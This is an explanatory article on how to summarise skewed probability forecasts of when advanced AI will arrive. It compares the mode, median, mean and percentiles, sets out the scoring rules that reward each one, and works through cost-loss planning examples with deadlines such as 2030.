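# Choosing a summary number for skewed forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

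## What a forecast of AI's arrival date contains

A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, known in the field as an AI timeline, is a probability distribution over dates. The forecaster picks a milestone and divides 100% of the probability among the dates when the world might first reach it. The milestone is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary and the forecast dates vary with them. Most readers see only a single year instead of the full distribution.

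The year readers see depends on which number summarises the forecast's distribution. Suppose a forecaster counts time in years from 1 January 2027 and gives the wait a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve, with a median of eight years and a standard deviation of 1 for the wait's natural logarithm. The most likely arrival date is then December 2029, arrival is as likely as not by January 2035, and the average arrival date is early 2040. All three statements are true of the same forecast, which also gives an 84% chance that advanced AI will not arrive before 2030, a few weeks after the most likely date.

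Nobody holds exactly this example forecast, and its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy, but its shape is realistic. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes a published forecast that peaks in 2028, has its median in 2030 and gives only a 27% chance of arrival by the peak.

### Several readings of one curve

A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve. The spread, written s, is the standard deviation of that bell curve, so it measures uncertainty as a factor rather than in years. With s = 1, the factor is e, about 2.7. The wait then has roughly a two-in-three chance of lying between eight years divided by 2.7 and eight years multiplied by 2.7, which puts arrival between December 2029 and the autumn of 2048.

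The probability density at a date is the chance of arrival per year around that date. For a wait of t years and a median of m years it is

f(t) = exp(−(ln(t/m))² / 2s²) / (t · s · √(2π)).

The mode is the date with the highest density. For a lognormal curve, mode = median × exp(−s²), which here gives 8 × 0.368 = 2.94 years, or December 2029. The density at that point is 8.2% per year, so even the most likely twelve-month period has at most about a one-in-twelve chance of including the arrival of advanced AI.

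| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it | Chance in that year, if not before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2028 | 6.4% | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| 2029 | 8.1% | 16.3% | 8.8% |
| 2030 | 8.1% | 24.4% | 9.7% |
| 2031 | 7.5% | 31.9% | 9.9% |
| 2032 | 6.8% | 38.7% | 9.9% |
| 2033 | 6.0% | 44.7% | 9.8% |
| 2034 | 5.3% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| 2035 | 4.7% | 54.7% | 9.4% |
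| 2045 | 1.5% | 80.6% | 7.3% |
| 2055 | 0.6% | 90.1% | 5.9% |

The modal year, the single calendar year with the most probability, is 2030, even though the density peaks in December 2029. The year 2030 holds 8.08% and 2029 holds 8.05%, a gap that rounding hides. The difference is trivial in substance, but it can shift the reported date by a year. Forecasters do quote modal years, and the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists a "modal year" and a "median arrival date" as separate entries for the same milestone.

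Adding up the density from the start gives the cumulative probability, the chance that arrival happens by a given date. It is F(t) = Φ(ln(t/m)/s), where Φ is the cumulative probability for the standard bell curve. For the start of 2030, t is 3 and ln(3/8) is −0.98, so the chance of arrival by then is Φ(−0.98), or 16%.

One can read the cumulative curve in either direction. Starting from a date gives a probability, such as 16% before 2030, and starting from a probability gives a date, which statisticians call a percentile or quantile. In this example the 16th percentile is the start of 2030, which is the same point on the curve and carries the same information. The research group Epoch AI gave both readings in a review of older forecasts. In October 2022 the forecast on the site Metaculus was a 29% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050. Its 10th percentile was 2025, its median was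 2039 and its 90th percentile was 2193. Those numbers are long out of date, but they show how skewed a forecast can be, with 14 years between the 10th percentile and the median and 154 between the median and the 90th.

The median, or 50th percentile, of the example curve falls at the start of January 2035. The 10th percentile is in March 2029 and the 90th is in October 2055. The span between them is the 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance of an earlier arrival and a 10% chance of a later one.

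The mean is the average date, with each possible date weighted by its probability. For a lognormal curve, mean = median × exp(s²/2), here 8 × 1.65 = 13.2 years, or early 2040. AI has a 69% chance of arriving by then. The mean is far above the median because the curve has a long tail. The latest tenth of outcomes, those after October 2055, account for 39% of the 13.2 years.

The last column of the table is the hazard, the chance of arrival in the next period given that AI has not arrived yet. The density starts to fall at the end of 2029, largely because in many possible futures AI has already arrived and cannot arrive again. The hazard keeps rising for about two more years, to just under 10%, and then declines slowly. If AGI has not arrived by January 2032, the chance that it arrives in the coming year is therefore higher than it was in the "most likely" year. The eventual decline is typical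 of lognormal curves. The software company Minitab's *Uses of the lognormal distribution to model reliability data* recommends them for electronic components whose risk of failure drops after a certain time.

### Why such forecasts lean right

A distribution with an early peak and a long tail of late values is right-skewed. Forecasts of AI's arrival nearly always have this shape, and there are at least three reasons to expect it.

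One reason these forecasts skew right is that arrival cannot lie in the past. The evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould made the same point about his own cancer in *The Median Isn't the Message* (Gould, 2013, a reprint of an older essay). In 1982 he learned that he had abdominal mesothelioma, with a median survival of eight months after diagnosis. He suspected that most people would read this as "I will probably be dead in eight months", but he first thought of the half of patients who live longer. He had good reason to expect to be among them, because he was young and doctors had caught the disease fairly early. He then saw that the curve had to skew right, because the shorter-lived half had to fit between zero and eight months while the other half could stretch out over years. He lived until 2002. The example curve has the same shape, with eight years in place of eight months. Half of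 the probability has to fit into 2027 to 2034, and the rest can spread over all the years after that.

Software task times are also "bounded by 0, but unbounded in the other direction", as Bernhardsson (2019) writes in *Why software projects take longer than you think*. A task expected to take a week can finish at most a week early, but it can run over by months. Bernhardsson compared estimated with actual times in a public dataset of software projects. The median ratio of actual to estimated time was exactly 1, so the estimates were good medians, but the mean ratio was 1.81. He warns that this single dataset may not be typical.

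Multiplication also skews forecasts. Suppose a milestone is a fixed distance away and would take eight years to reach at the pace the forecaster expects. At twice that pace it takes four years, and at half the pace it takes sixteen, so an error of the same factor either brings arrival forward by four years or delays it by eight. *Analyzing lognormal data*, a guide for pharmacologists by Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025), shows the effect with 1,000 simulated throws of four dice. The sums of the four numbers formed a symmetrical histogram, but the products formed a lopsided one. The pace of AI plausibly depends on several factors that multiply, such as spending, chip performance and algorithmic efficiency, and the product of many independent positive factors tends towards a lognormal curve.

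The skew can also come from chance in the research itself, even when the forecaster knows the average pace exactly. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, model AI that improves AI, with each new idea multiplying capability and so hastening the next idea. In the smooth version of the model, with their illustrative settings, capability becomes infinite after exactly 16.65 months. They then let ideas arrive at random moments. If each idea is tiny, the random waits average out and the date hardly changes. If progress comes in a few big ideas, the date depends mostly on the first waits, which can be long. The average time to the first doubling of capability is about four months when ideas add 1% each, and about fifteen months when each idea brings a tenfold jump. The forecast does not become more precise in relative terms as the date approaches, because the remaining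 wait, measured against the current pace of ideas, always has the same skewed distribution. Li and colleagues offer these numbers to illustrate a mechanism, not as forecasts.

There are also specific reasons to expect a long delay if AGI does not come soon. In a post on timelines for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel wrote that "AGI timelines are very lognormal". He argued that progress over the previous decade had come from raising the computing power used in training more than fourfold a year. Limits on chips, electricity and the share of the economy that training can absorb would prevent this from continuing past 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, where researchers would also use up the easy gains, so the chance of AGI in any given year would drop sharply. This argument implies a steeper fall in the hazard than the example curve has, where it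 falls only from 9.9% in 2032 to 7.3% in 2045.

That mismatch is a reason not to rely too heavily on the lognormal formula. In a forum thread titled *What's a good probability distribution family*, one reply calls the lognormal a good first guess for AGI timelines but considers both tails too thin, and proposes the heavier-tailed log-logistic curve among others. Another reply prefers a mixture of several lognormals. Someone who thinks like Patel might well want a mixture, with one hump for success through scaling this decade and a low, wide one for every other path.

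The choice of curve also affects the summaries. On a lognormal curve, the mode always comes before the median and the median before the mean. Many textbooks teach that the median comes before the mean as a general rule for right-skewed data, but von Hippel (2005) points out in *Mean, Median, and Skew* that this rule fails surprisingly often. It can fail when a distribution has several peaks, or when one tail is long but the other is heavy, and it fails most often when the values are discrete. The order usually holds for a forecast with one peak and a long late tail, but it is worth checking when there are two peaks.

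### Three curves with the same median

Two forecasters can agree on the median arrival date and still differ a great deal. In all the curves below, the chance that advanced AI arrives by the start of January 2035 is 50%, and only the spread differs.

| | Spread 0.5 | Spread 1 | Spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | March 2033 | December 2029 | November 2027 |
| Median | January 2035 | January 2035 | January 2035 |
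| Mean | January 2036 | early 2040 | August 2051 |
| Chance before 2030 | 2.5% | 16% | 26% |
| Chance by the mode | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| 80% interval | 2031 to 2042 | 2029 to 2055 | 2028 to 2081 |

As uncertainty grows, the mode moves earlier, the mean moves later and the median doesn't change. The mode moves earlier because half of the probability always falls in the eight years before 2035, and a wider spread concentrates more of that half near the starting date in 2027. The other half thins out over many decades and forms no peak, even though the chance of waiting past the end of 2054 rises from 0.6% with spread 0.5 to 20% with spread 1.5.

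So a change in the mode is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose a forecaster loses confidence in an earlier analysis and moves from the curve with spread 0.5 to the one with spread 1.5, without having found any evidence that AI is nearer. The most likely date moves more than five years earlier, from 2033 to 2027, and a reporter who follows only that number would write that the forecaster now expects AI much sooner. The new date, November 2027, comes from the least confident of the three forecasts, which gives AI a 7% chance of arriving by then, but readers might take such a near date as a sign of confidence.

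The chance of arrival before 2030 also rises with uncertainty, from 2.5% to 26%, but this increase is real. Someone who has to be ready by the end of 2029 faces about ten times as much risk under the widest curve as under the narrowest. The median doesn't show this difference because it is 2035 for both curves.

Bernhardsson made the same comparison for three software tasks, each with a median of one week, with spreads of 0.5, 1 and 2. The means were 1.13, 1.65 and 7.39 weeks. The mean total for the three tasks is the sum of their means, just over ten weeks, but the median total is four weeks, which is more than the three weeks given by adding their medians. Similarly, if an AI milestone requires several uncertain steps one after another, adding the median time for each step will usually give too early a median for the milestone.

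### When the milestone may never come

All the curves so far eventually reach 100%, but many forecasters would reserve some probability for AGI never being built, perhaps because of an unrelated catastrophe or a lasting ban. If "never" has a 10% chance and the example curve describes the other 90%, every cumulative probability shrinks by a tenth. The chance of arrival before 2030 falls from 16% to 15%. The median moves to March 2036, when the original curve reaches 55.6%, because nine tenths of 55.6% is 50%. The mode stays the same because the peak is lower but in the same place.

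If a forecast gives a 10% chance that AGI never arrives, its mean is infinite, because the average includes an infinitely long wait. Some people call the mean undefined instead, because they don't count "never" as a date. The 80% interval also has no upper end, because the cumulative probability of arrival approaches 90% but never reaches it. If the chance of "never" were above 50%, the median outcome would be that AGI does not arrive.

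A forecast can give some probability to "never" without a separate assumption. In the model by Li and colleagues, runaway progress is certain if the returns to research effort outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and impossible otherwise, so anyone unsure which side of that threshold the world is on already gives "never" some probability. Even above the threshold, where arrival is certain, the mean wait can be infinite. If the world may be only just above it, the chance of still waiting after t years shrinks in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for a finite mean. The curve that Bernhardsson fitted to his data on ordinary software projects also had an infinite mean once he allowed for not knowing a task's spread in advance.

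This trouble with the mean prompted a short forum post in April 2026, *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, about people using the phrase without saying which summary they mean. The writer first took "two years" to be the mean, then noticed that any chance of "never" rules this out. That left the median and the conditional mean, which averages only over futures in which AGI arrives. The writer guesses that most people intend the median, since the forecasting sites and surveys that define their number generally use it. A commenter replied that they usually think in terms of the mode, which makes timelines sound shorter.

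A forecast of "two years" implies an earlier arrival if two years is the median than if it is the mode, and earlier still if it is the mean. How much earlier depends on the spread. On a curve with spread 1 and no chance that AGI never arrives, the chance of AGI within two years is 16% if two years is the mode, 50% if it is the median, and 69% if it is the mean. The chance reaches 50% after 5.4 years if two years is the mode, and after about fifteen months if it is the mean.

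## Statistical theory: what each summary rewards and ignores

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) argues that asking for a single number is not meaningful unless the person asking either names the summary they want, such as the mean or the median, or announces in advance how large a penalty each possible error will carry. Statisticians call this penalty rule a scoring function. It takes the forecast date and the actual date and returns a number, with lower numbers for better forecasts.

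Gneiting used simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price to show what goes wrong when forecasters don't know how they will be scored. A statistician, who knew the process behind the prices, forecast the true mean every day. An optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician had the lowest average squared error. But the pessimist narrowly won on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and won easily on percentage error, while the optimist won on error relative to the forecast. The statistician lost on these three measures only because the mean does not minimise them. A fourth forecaster, who knew each measure beforehand and chose the number to suit it, matched or beat the others on all four.

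Forecasters who aren't told which summary to report choose different ones. In *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006) found that economic forecasters summarised their distributions in different ways and tended to report numbers more favourable than the middle of those distributions. They recommended that surveys ask for probabilities instead. In *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019) analysed nearly 4,000 answers to a New York Federal Reserve question, "What do you believe your annual earnings will be in four months?" The answers were consistent with people reporting their mode, but not their mean or median. Federal Reserve staff forecasts of US GDP were consistent with the mean. In *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation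 with generalized Huber loss*, Taggart (2022) reports that even Australia's weather bureau had no policy on which number its forecasters should give for the day's maximum temperature. There is little reason to think that people who give a year for AGI are more consistent with one another.

### Which date minimises which penalty

Suppose a forecaster believes the example curve and names the date x, and AI then arrives at date y. The best x has the lowest average penalty over all the arrival dates on the curve.

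If the penalty for a forecast x is the squared error, (x − y)², where y is the arrival date, the average penalty equals the variance of y plus (x − mean)². The choice of x doesn't affect the variance, so the average penalty is smallest when x is the mean.

When the penalty is the absolute error, |x − y|, moving the forecast date x one day later adds a day to the error if AI arrives before x and removes a day if it arrives after. The move lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of arrival by x is below 50%, so the median minimizes the expected penalty.

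A third kind of penalty is hit-or-miss. It is zero if x is within c years of the arrival and a fixed amount otherwise, so the best x is the middle of the most probable window of length 2c. This penalty rewards the mode only in the limit as c shrinks to zero, though people sometimes leave out that condition. On a right-skewed curve, a wider window reaches further into the late side, so its middle comes after the peak. For a lognormal curve, the middle is √(mode² + c²) years from the start. On the example curve, the best x is February 2030 when c is 1 and October 2032 when c is 5.

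The allowed error can also be proportional to the forecast. Gneiting cites a proposal by Henderson, Jones and Stare to count a two-month prognosis as accurate if the patient dies between about one and four months later. If the same factor of two is allowed on the example curve, the best single answer is eight years, which is the median, and its window runs from January 2031 to January 2043.

Businesses often use percentage error, |x − y| / y, where x and y are now waiting times. Gneiting warns that it favours severe underforecasts, because the error from an underestimate can't exceed 100%, while the error from an overestimate can be far larger. The best answer is the median of a reweighted curve, in which the density at each date is divided by the wait until then. For any lognormal curve, this median equals the original curve's mode, so a forecaster whose wait is judged by percentage error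 should say December 2029.

| Penalty | Best answer | On the example curve |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in years | Mean | early 2040 |
| Absolute error in years | Median | January 2035 |
| Absolute error, with late dates costing 3 times as much | 25th percentile | January 2031 |
| Absolute error, with late dates costing 9 times as much | 10th percentile | March 2029 |
| Fixed charge for missing by over a year | Middle of the best two-year window | February 2030 |
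| Fixed charge for missing by over five years | Middle of the best ten-year window | October 2032 |
| Fixed charge for missing by over a factor of two | Middle of the best window in logarithmic time | January 2035 |
| Percentage error in the wait | Median of the reweighted curve | December 2029 |

All eight answers are honest reports of the same beliefs, and they span almost eleven years.

### The percentile rule

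For many purposes, a date that is too late does more harm than one that is too early, because AI then arrives before anyone who relied on the date expects it. Suppose each year too late does k times as much harm as each year too early.

The one-day argument still works. Let F(x) be the chance of arrival by x. Naming a date one day later costs an extra k if AI arrives before x, which has probability F(x), and saves 1 if it arrives after, which has probability 1 − F(x). The two balance when k × F(x) = 1 − F(x), so

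F(x) = 1 / (1 + k).

The best date is therefore the 1/(1 + k) quantile. With k = 1 this is the median, January 2035. With k = 3 it is the 25th percentile, late January 2031, and with k = 9 it is the 10th percentile, March 2029.

Using the wrong percentile can roughly double the expected loss. If being one year too early counts as a loss of 1, someone with k = 9 has an expected loss of 11.7 from naming March 2029 and 24.3 from naming the median.

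The rule can also be used in reverse, to find how bad being late must be relative to being early to justify a given date. The 30th percentile, which a proposal discussed later recommends for planning, is the best date if k is about 2.3. The mean of the example curve is its 69th percentile, so it suits someone for whom being early is more than twice as bad as being late. The mode is the 16th percentile, which implies k = 5.3. That figure rises with the spread of the curve, from k = 2.2 at a spread of 0.5 to k = 14 at a spread of 1.5. A planner who always uses the mode therefore acts as if lateness matters more when the forecast is vaguer, which is hard to defend as a general policy.

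The rule assumes that the penalty rises in proportion to the error, so that being four years late is twice as bad as being two years late. If AI may never arrive, the average error in years is infinite whatever date one names, so the error has to be measured differently. Gneiting's general result allows this, because the same percentile is still the best answer if errors are measured on any increasing scale. For instance, one can stop counting years at 2100 and treat "never" as 2100. The percentile remains the best date as long as it falls before 2100.

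### What a summary leaves out

If the latest tenth of outcomes in the example curve, those after October 2055, each came a century later, the mean would move ten years, from early 2040 to early 2050. The median, the mode, the 10th percentile and the chance of arrival before 2030 would not change. As Taggart points out, changes elsewhere in a distribution don't affect a percentile, but changes in the tails generally affect the mean. The mean is therefore a poor choice when nobody can say much about the tail, and a better one when the length of a very long wait matters.

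With the tail restored, the forecaster might hear of an ambitious project due to finish in June 2028, assign an extra 1% probability to that month, and scale down everything else to make room. The density in June 2028 rises above 18% per year, more than double the old peak, so the mode moves a year and a half earlier. The median moves by about five weeks. The mode depends only on where the density is highest, and a narrow spike can be very high while containing hardly any probability.

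### Why no penalty rewards the mode in general

A summary is elicitable if some scoring function makes its true value the uniquely best answer, whatever distribution the forecaster holds. The mean and all the percentiles are elicitable under mild conditions, but the variance is not. If two distributions share the same value of an elicitable summary, any mixture of them must share it too. The variance fails this test because mixing two distributions with the same variance but different means gives a larger variance.

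If two distributions have the same mode, any mixture of them has that mode too. The mode could therefore still be elicitable, and in 2010 Gneiting wrote that he did not know whether it was. Heinrich (2014), in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, proved that it is not when the forecaster's distribution can have any density. The proof relies on tall spikes that contain almost no probability, like the one in June 2028 but more extreme. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, explained that the difficulty arises because no sample, however large, is guaranteed to include a value close to the mode.

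They also doubted that this mattered much in practice, since most applied work assumes a smooth curve with one peak. So they examined that case and found that no scoring function rewards the mode there either. Their argument starts from a flat distribution, such as one spread evenly over the 2030s. A very slight tilt can make it peak in either 2031 or 2038. A scoring function that rewards the mode must favour 2031 in the first case and 2038 in the second, however slight the tilt. As the tilt vanishes, both cases become the same flat distribution, so the two answers must have the same average penalty over it. The same is true of every flat distribution that covers both dates. The proof then shows that the penalty cannot depend on the answer at all, so it cannot reward the mode or any other summary.

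Some summaries that can't be elicited directly can be calculated from others that can. For example, the variance can be calculated from the mean and the average of the squares. In *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) showed that no finite list of summaries is enough to calculate the mode when the distribution may have several peaks. Their result assumes that each summary has a simple check that averages to zero only when the answer is right, as the forecast error does for the mean. The only general alternative is to elicit the whole distribution and read the mode off it. Frongillo and Kash (2018) note in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* that this method works for any summary.

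Using the middle of a narrow window instead is legitimate in theory but unreliable with data. Dearborn and Frongillo repeated one of Heinrich's experiments on a curve with two humps of nearly equal height, a narrow one holding a quarter of the probability and a wide one holding the rest. The narrow hump was slightly higher, so it contained the mode. They ran 1,000 trials for each of six window widths, drawing 10,000 observations in each trial and finding the most crowded window. Even at the best width, the middle of that window was nearer the correct hump in only 447 of the 1,000 trials. A two-humped AI timeline would have a similar shape, and we will get only one observation.

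The mode is still meaningful despite these results, and a forecaster can still report it honestly. The results also depend on allowing a broad class of curves. If everyone agreed that a forecast was lognormal, its median and 10th percentile would determine its spread and therefore its mode, and reporting the mode would minimize expected percentage error. But people disagree about the right shape for AI timelines.

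A modal calendar year avoids the problem because it comes from a finite list. If the penalty is 1 for naming the wrong year and 0 for the right one, the expected penalty is one minus the probability of the year named, so the best answer is the most probable year. Modal years like those the AI Futures Project quotes can therefore be scored. But *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* (Gneiting, 2017) proves that the most probable category is always the best answer only when every mistake carries the same penalty. Oddly, a forecaster who says 2030 must then lose as much if AI arrives in 2031 as if it arrives in 2060. The penalty also barely separates the candidates, since on the example curve 2030 is wrong 91.9% of the time and 2035 is wrong 95.3% of the time.

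### Changing the axis or the bins

Forecasters can measure a wait in years, but those who expect errors to multiply often use its logarithm. Both scales give the same median date. If half the probability lies before eight years, half also lies before the logarithm of eight years, which converts back to January 2035. The same is true of every other percentile.

The mode changes when the axis switches from calendar time to logarithmic time, because density is probability per unit of the axis. Equal steps in logarithmic time cover few calendar days early on and many later, so later dates gain density relative to earlier ones. On the example curve, the peak moves from December 2029 to January 2035. The mean also moves, from early 2040 to January 2035, when it is calculated by averaging the logarithms and converting back.

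Another forecaster might express the same beliefs as a pace, the fraction of the remaining distance that AI covers per year. An eight-year wait is a pace of one eighth. The most likely pace is then about 4.6% a year, which corresponds to arrival in the autumn of 2048. So the same beliefs about when AI will arrive can give a "most likely" outcome in 2029, 2035 or 2048, depending on how they are expressed. Calendar time is the natural scale for a date, and a forecaster can reasonably use it when reporting a mode, but they need to state that choice.

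Grouping dates into bins has a similar effect. The most probable month on the example curve is December 2029, with a 0.7% chance, while the most probable calendar year is 2030 and the most probable decade is the 2030s, with 52%. Uneven bins distort the mode more. If a questionnaire offers "before 2030", "2030 to 2034", "2035 to 2049" and "later", the probabilities are 16%, 34%, 35% and 15%, so the modal answer is 2035 to 2049. Splitting that option at 2040 changes the modal answer to 2030 to 2034 without any change in the forecast. The cumulative probabilities at the boundaries, 16% by the start of 2030 and 50% by the start of 2035, are the same under either layout.

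### What one arrival can test

A milestone arrives once, if at all, and for years the only evidence may be that it has not arrived yet. When a forecast's headline date passes without AI, how much that counts against the forecast depends on which summary the date was, though people often treat the forecast as refuted regardless. If the example curve is right, there is an 84% chance that AI will not have arrived by the mode, in December 2029, so the forecaster should expect that date to pass without it. There is a 50% chance that AI will not have arrived by the median.

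A rival curve with the same spread as the example curve but a median at the start of 2030 gives a 50% chance that AI will not have arrived by then. The example curve gives an 84% chance. If that date passes without AI, someone who had found the two curves equally credible should put 63% on the example curve and 37% on the rival. If AI has still not arrived by October 2037, the rival's 90th percentile, the split is 79% to 21%, which is real evidence against the rival but well short of a refutation.

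Scoring only the median is worse, because the curves with spreads 0.5, 1 and 1.5 share a median and so get the same absolute error whatever happens. Before AI arrives, it also can't distinguish between medians that are still in the future. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, handle events that have not happened by a cut-off date by replacing every later date, forecast or actual, with the cut-off. If AI has not arrived by January 2030, medians of 2035 and 2100 both become January 2030 and get a penalty of zero.

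A proper scoring rule applies to a probability or a whole distribution instead of a single date, and forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier's 1950 score for yes-or-no events, (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the forecaster believes the probability is q, the expected score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at p = q.

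We can score the three curves this way on whether AI arrives before 2030. From the narrowest curve to the widest, the penalties are 0.95, 0.70 and 0.55 if it does, and 0.001, 0.03 and 0.07 if it doesn't. The most confident forecaster, who has the narrowest curve, therefore does slightly better than the others if AI hasn't arrived by then, but much worse if it has.

A forecaster can give the probability that AI will arrive by each of several dates, and each probability can be scored when its date comes. Adding up the Brier scores for every possible date gives the continuous ranked probability score, which uses the whole forecast distribution. In its usual form, this score needs a finite mean, so it excludes forecasts with some chance of "never". Stopping the sum at a cut-off date allows these forecasts to be included and scored before AI has arrived.

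The logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses, can also score a forecast before AI has arrived. If AI has arrived by the cut-off, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the forecast's density at the arrival date. If it hasn't, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to arrival after the cut-off. If AI has not arrived by January 2030, for example, the penalty is 0.18 for the example curve and 0.69 for the rival.

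Waghmare and Ziegel report that two established scores for unfinished waits are not proper, so a forecaster could gain by misreporting. Jonkers and colleagues found that scores whose weights come from the forecast itself can rank a wrong forecast above the true distribution. Two imperfect forecasters can also rank differently under different proper rules, however much data there is, so forecasters should know the rule and the cut-off before they answer.

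Scoring the full curve doesn't create more evidence, because a single arrival date settles all the yes-or-no questions about a milestone. Twenty probabilities for one milestone are therefore not twenty independent tests. Averaging scores over many different milestones would give better evidence of a forecaster's skill. For dates after the cut-off, the score tests only their total probability. Waghmare and Ziegel note that even with unlimited observations, proper scoring rules can't establish how a distribution behaves in its extreme tail. A forecast's claims about the 2080s have a large effect on its mean, but they will be among the last that anyone can check.

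## Decisions with a deadline, and why 2030 is used

Many decisions about AI require the chance that it arrives before a deadline, rather than an arrival date. Weather forecasters have long had a rule for using such a chance, called the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, written for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, explains the model and traces it back to the 1920s. For example, a road authority can grit the roads at a cost C, whether or not ice forms. If it doesn't grit, it suffers a loss L if ice forms and pays nothing otherwise.

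When the chance of ice is q, gritting costs C for certain and not gritting costs q × L on average. Gritting is the cheaper choice if q × L is more than C, which is the same as

q > C/L.

The fraction C/L is the cost-loss ratio, and the authority should act whenever the probability exceeds it.

Suppose a government can pay $1 billion for an emergency unit that will operate until the end of 2029, when a permanent agency takes over. The unit will prevent a $10 billion loss if advanced AI arrives before 2030, and no loss otherwise. The cost-loss ratio is 0.1, so the government should pay if the chance of arrival before 2030 is above 10%. Whether it is above 10% depends on which of the three curves the government uses, even though all three have a median of January 2035.

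| | Spread 0.5 | Spread 1 | Spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival before 2030 | 2.5% | 16% | 26% |
| Average loss without the unit | $0.25 billion | $1.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Pay $1 billion for the unit? | No | Yes | Yes |

A planner who knows only the median can't tell these cases apart. This planner would probably take "2035" to mean that AI won't arrive before 2030, and so refuse all three times. That amounts to a threshold of 50%, which is right only if the unit costs half as much as the loss it prevents. On the widest curve, refusing costs the government an extra $1.6 billion on average.

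Richardson found the same effect in five-day forecasts of more than a millimetre of rain in a day. A single yes-or-no forecast was useless to anyone with a cost-loss ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities from running the weather model many times were more useful to every user, because each could act at their own threshold. The few real ratios Richardson could find were low: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads. AI safeguards may not have similar ratios, but where they do, a government should pay for them long before early arrival becomes more likely than not.

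The rule assumes that one can put numbers on the losses and that only the average loss matters. Averages suit a road authority, which faces the same choice on many winter nights, better than they suit a government that will see AI arrive once. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) extends the analysis of weather warnings from average losses to extreme ones. A government that would struggle to absorb a $10 billion loss might count it as $20 billion, which lowers its threshold from 10% to 5%. Other considerations raise the threshold. If the unit would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles from 10% to 20%, and only the widest curve gives a "yes". A false alarm may also make people less willing to act on the next warning, and the government should add that to the cost.

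### The deadline comes from the lead time

The example so far assumes that the emergency unit is ready as soon as the government pays for it. If recruiting takes a year, the unit can help only if AI arrives in 2028 or 2029, and if it takes two years, only if AI arrives in 2029. The government then needs the probability that AI arrives while the unit is working.

| Time to set up the unit | Spread 0.5 | Spread 1 | Spread 1.5 |
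|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5%, no | 16%, yes | 26%, yes |
| One year | 2.5%, no | 14%, yes | 17%, yes |
| Two years | 2.2%, no | 8.1%, no | 7.9%, no |

If the unit takes two years to set up, spending the $1 billion isn't justified under any of the three curves. The widest curve still gives a 26% chance of AI before 2030, but most of that probability falls in 2027 and 2028, before the unit would be running.

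Other projects are useful only if AI arrives late. Suppose a research programme starts in January 2027, takes eight years, and is worthless if AI arrives before it ends. It ends on the median date of all three curves, so its chance of success is 50% on each, and it is worth funding if success would bring in more than twice its cost. The planner needs only the median for this programme, but would also need the spread for a programme of any other length. The next table gives the chance that AI arrives before a project that starts in January 2027 is finished.

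| Lead time | Finished in January | Spread 0.5 | Spread 1 | Spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2028 | under 0.1% | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| 3 years | 2030 | 2.5% | 16% | 26% |
| 5 years | 2032 | 17% | 32% | 38% |
| 8 years | 2035 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 years | 2039 | 79% | 66% | 61% |
| 20 years | 2047 | 97% | 82% | 73% |

Greater uncertainty about when AI will arrive strengthens the case both for quick protection, such as paying for the emergency unit, and for very slow projects, such as planting an orchard. A twenty-year project's chance of finishing before AI arrives rises from 3% on the narrowest curve to 27% on the widest.

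Lead times vary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by independent experts, building a chip factory typically takes three to five years. Hospitals often need another three to five years to widely adopt a diagnostic system after it matches human accuracy in research. For preparations like these, the relevant deadline falls between 2030 and 2032 if work starts now.

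A planner choosing between starting now and starting a year later needs the probability that AI arrives in the one year when the preparation would be ready only if started now. This single-year probability is useful here, though it is a poor headline number for a forecast. A three-year preparation begun in January 2027 is ready in January 2030, and one begun a year later is ready in January 2031. The delay does harm only if AI arrives in 2030, which has an 8.1% chance on the example curve. For an eight-year preparation, a year's delay matters only if AI arrives in 2035, which has a 4.7% chance.

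### When one probability is not enough

A government can buy some protection a year at a time. Suppose it can hire the emergency unit each January for 5% of the loss the unit would prevent if AI arrived that year. It should hire the unit whenever the hazard, the chance that AI arrives that year if it hasn't already, is above 5%. On the narrowest curve, it should start paying in 2030. On the example curve, it should start in 2028 and continue into the 2060s if AI still hasn't arrived. On the widest curve, it should start immediately and stop around 2040. These dates assume that the government learns nothing except that AI hasn't arrived, so it should recalculate whenever the forecast changes.

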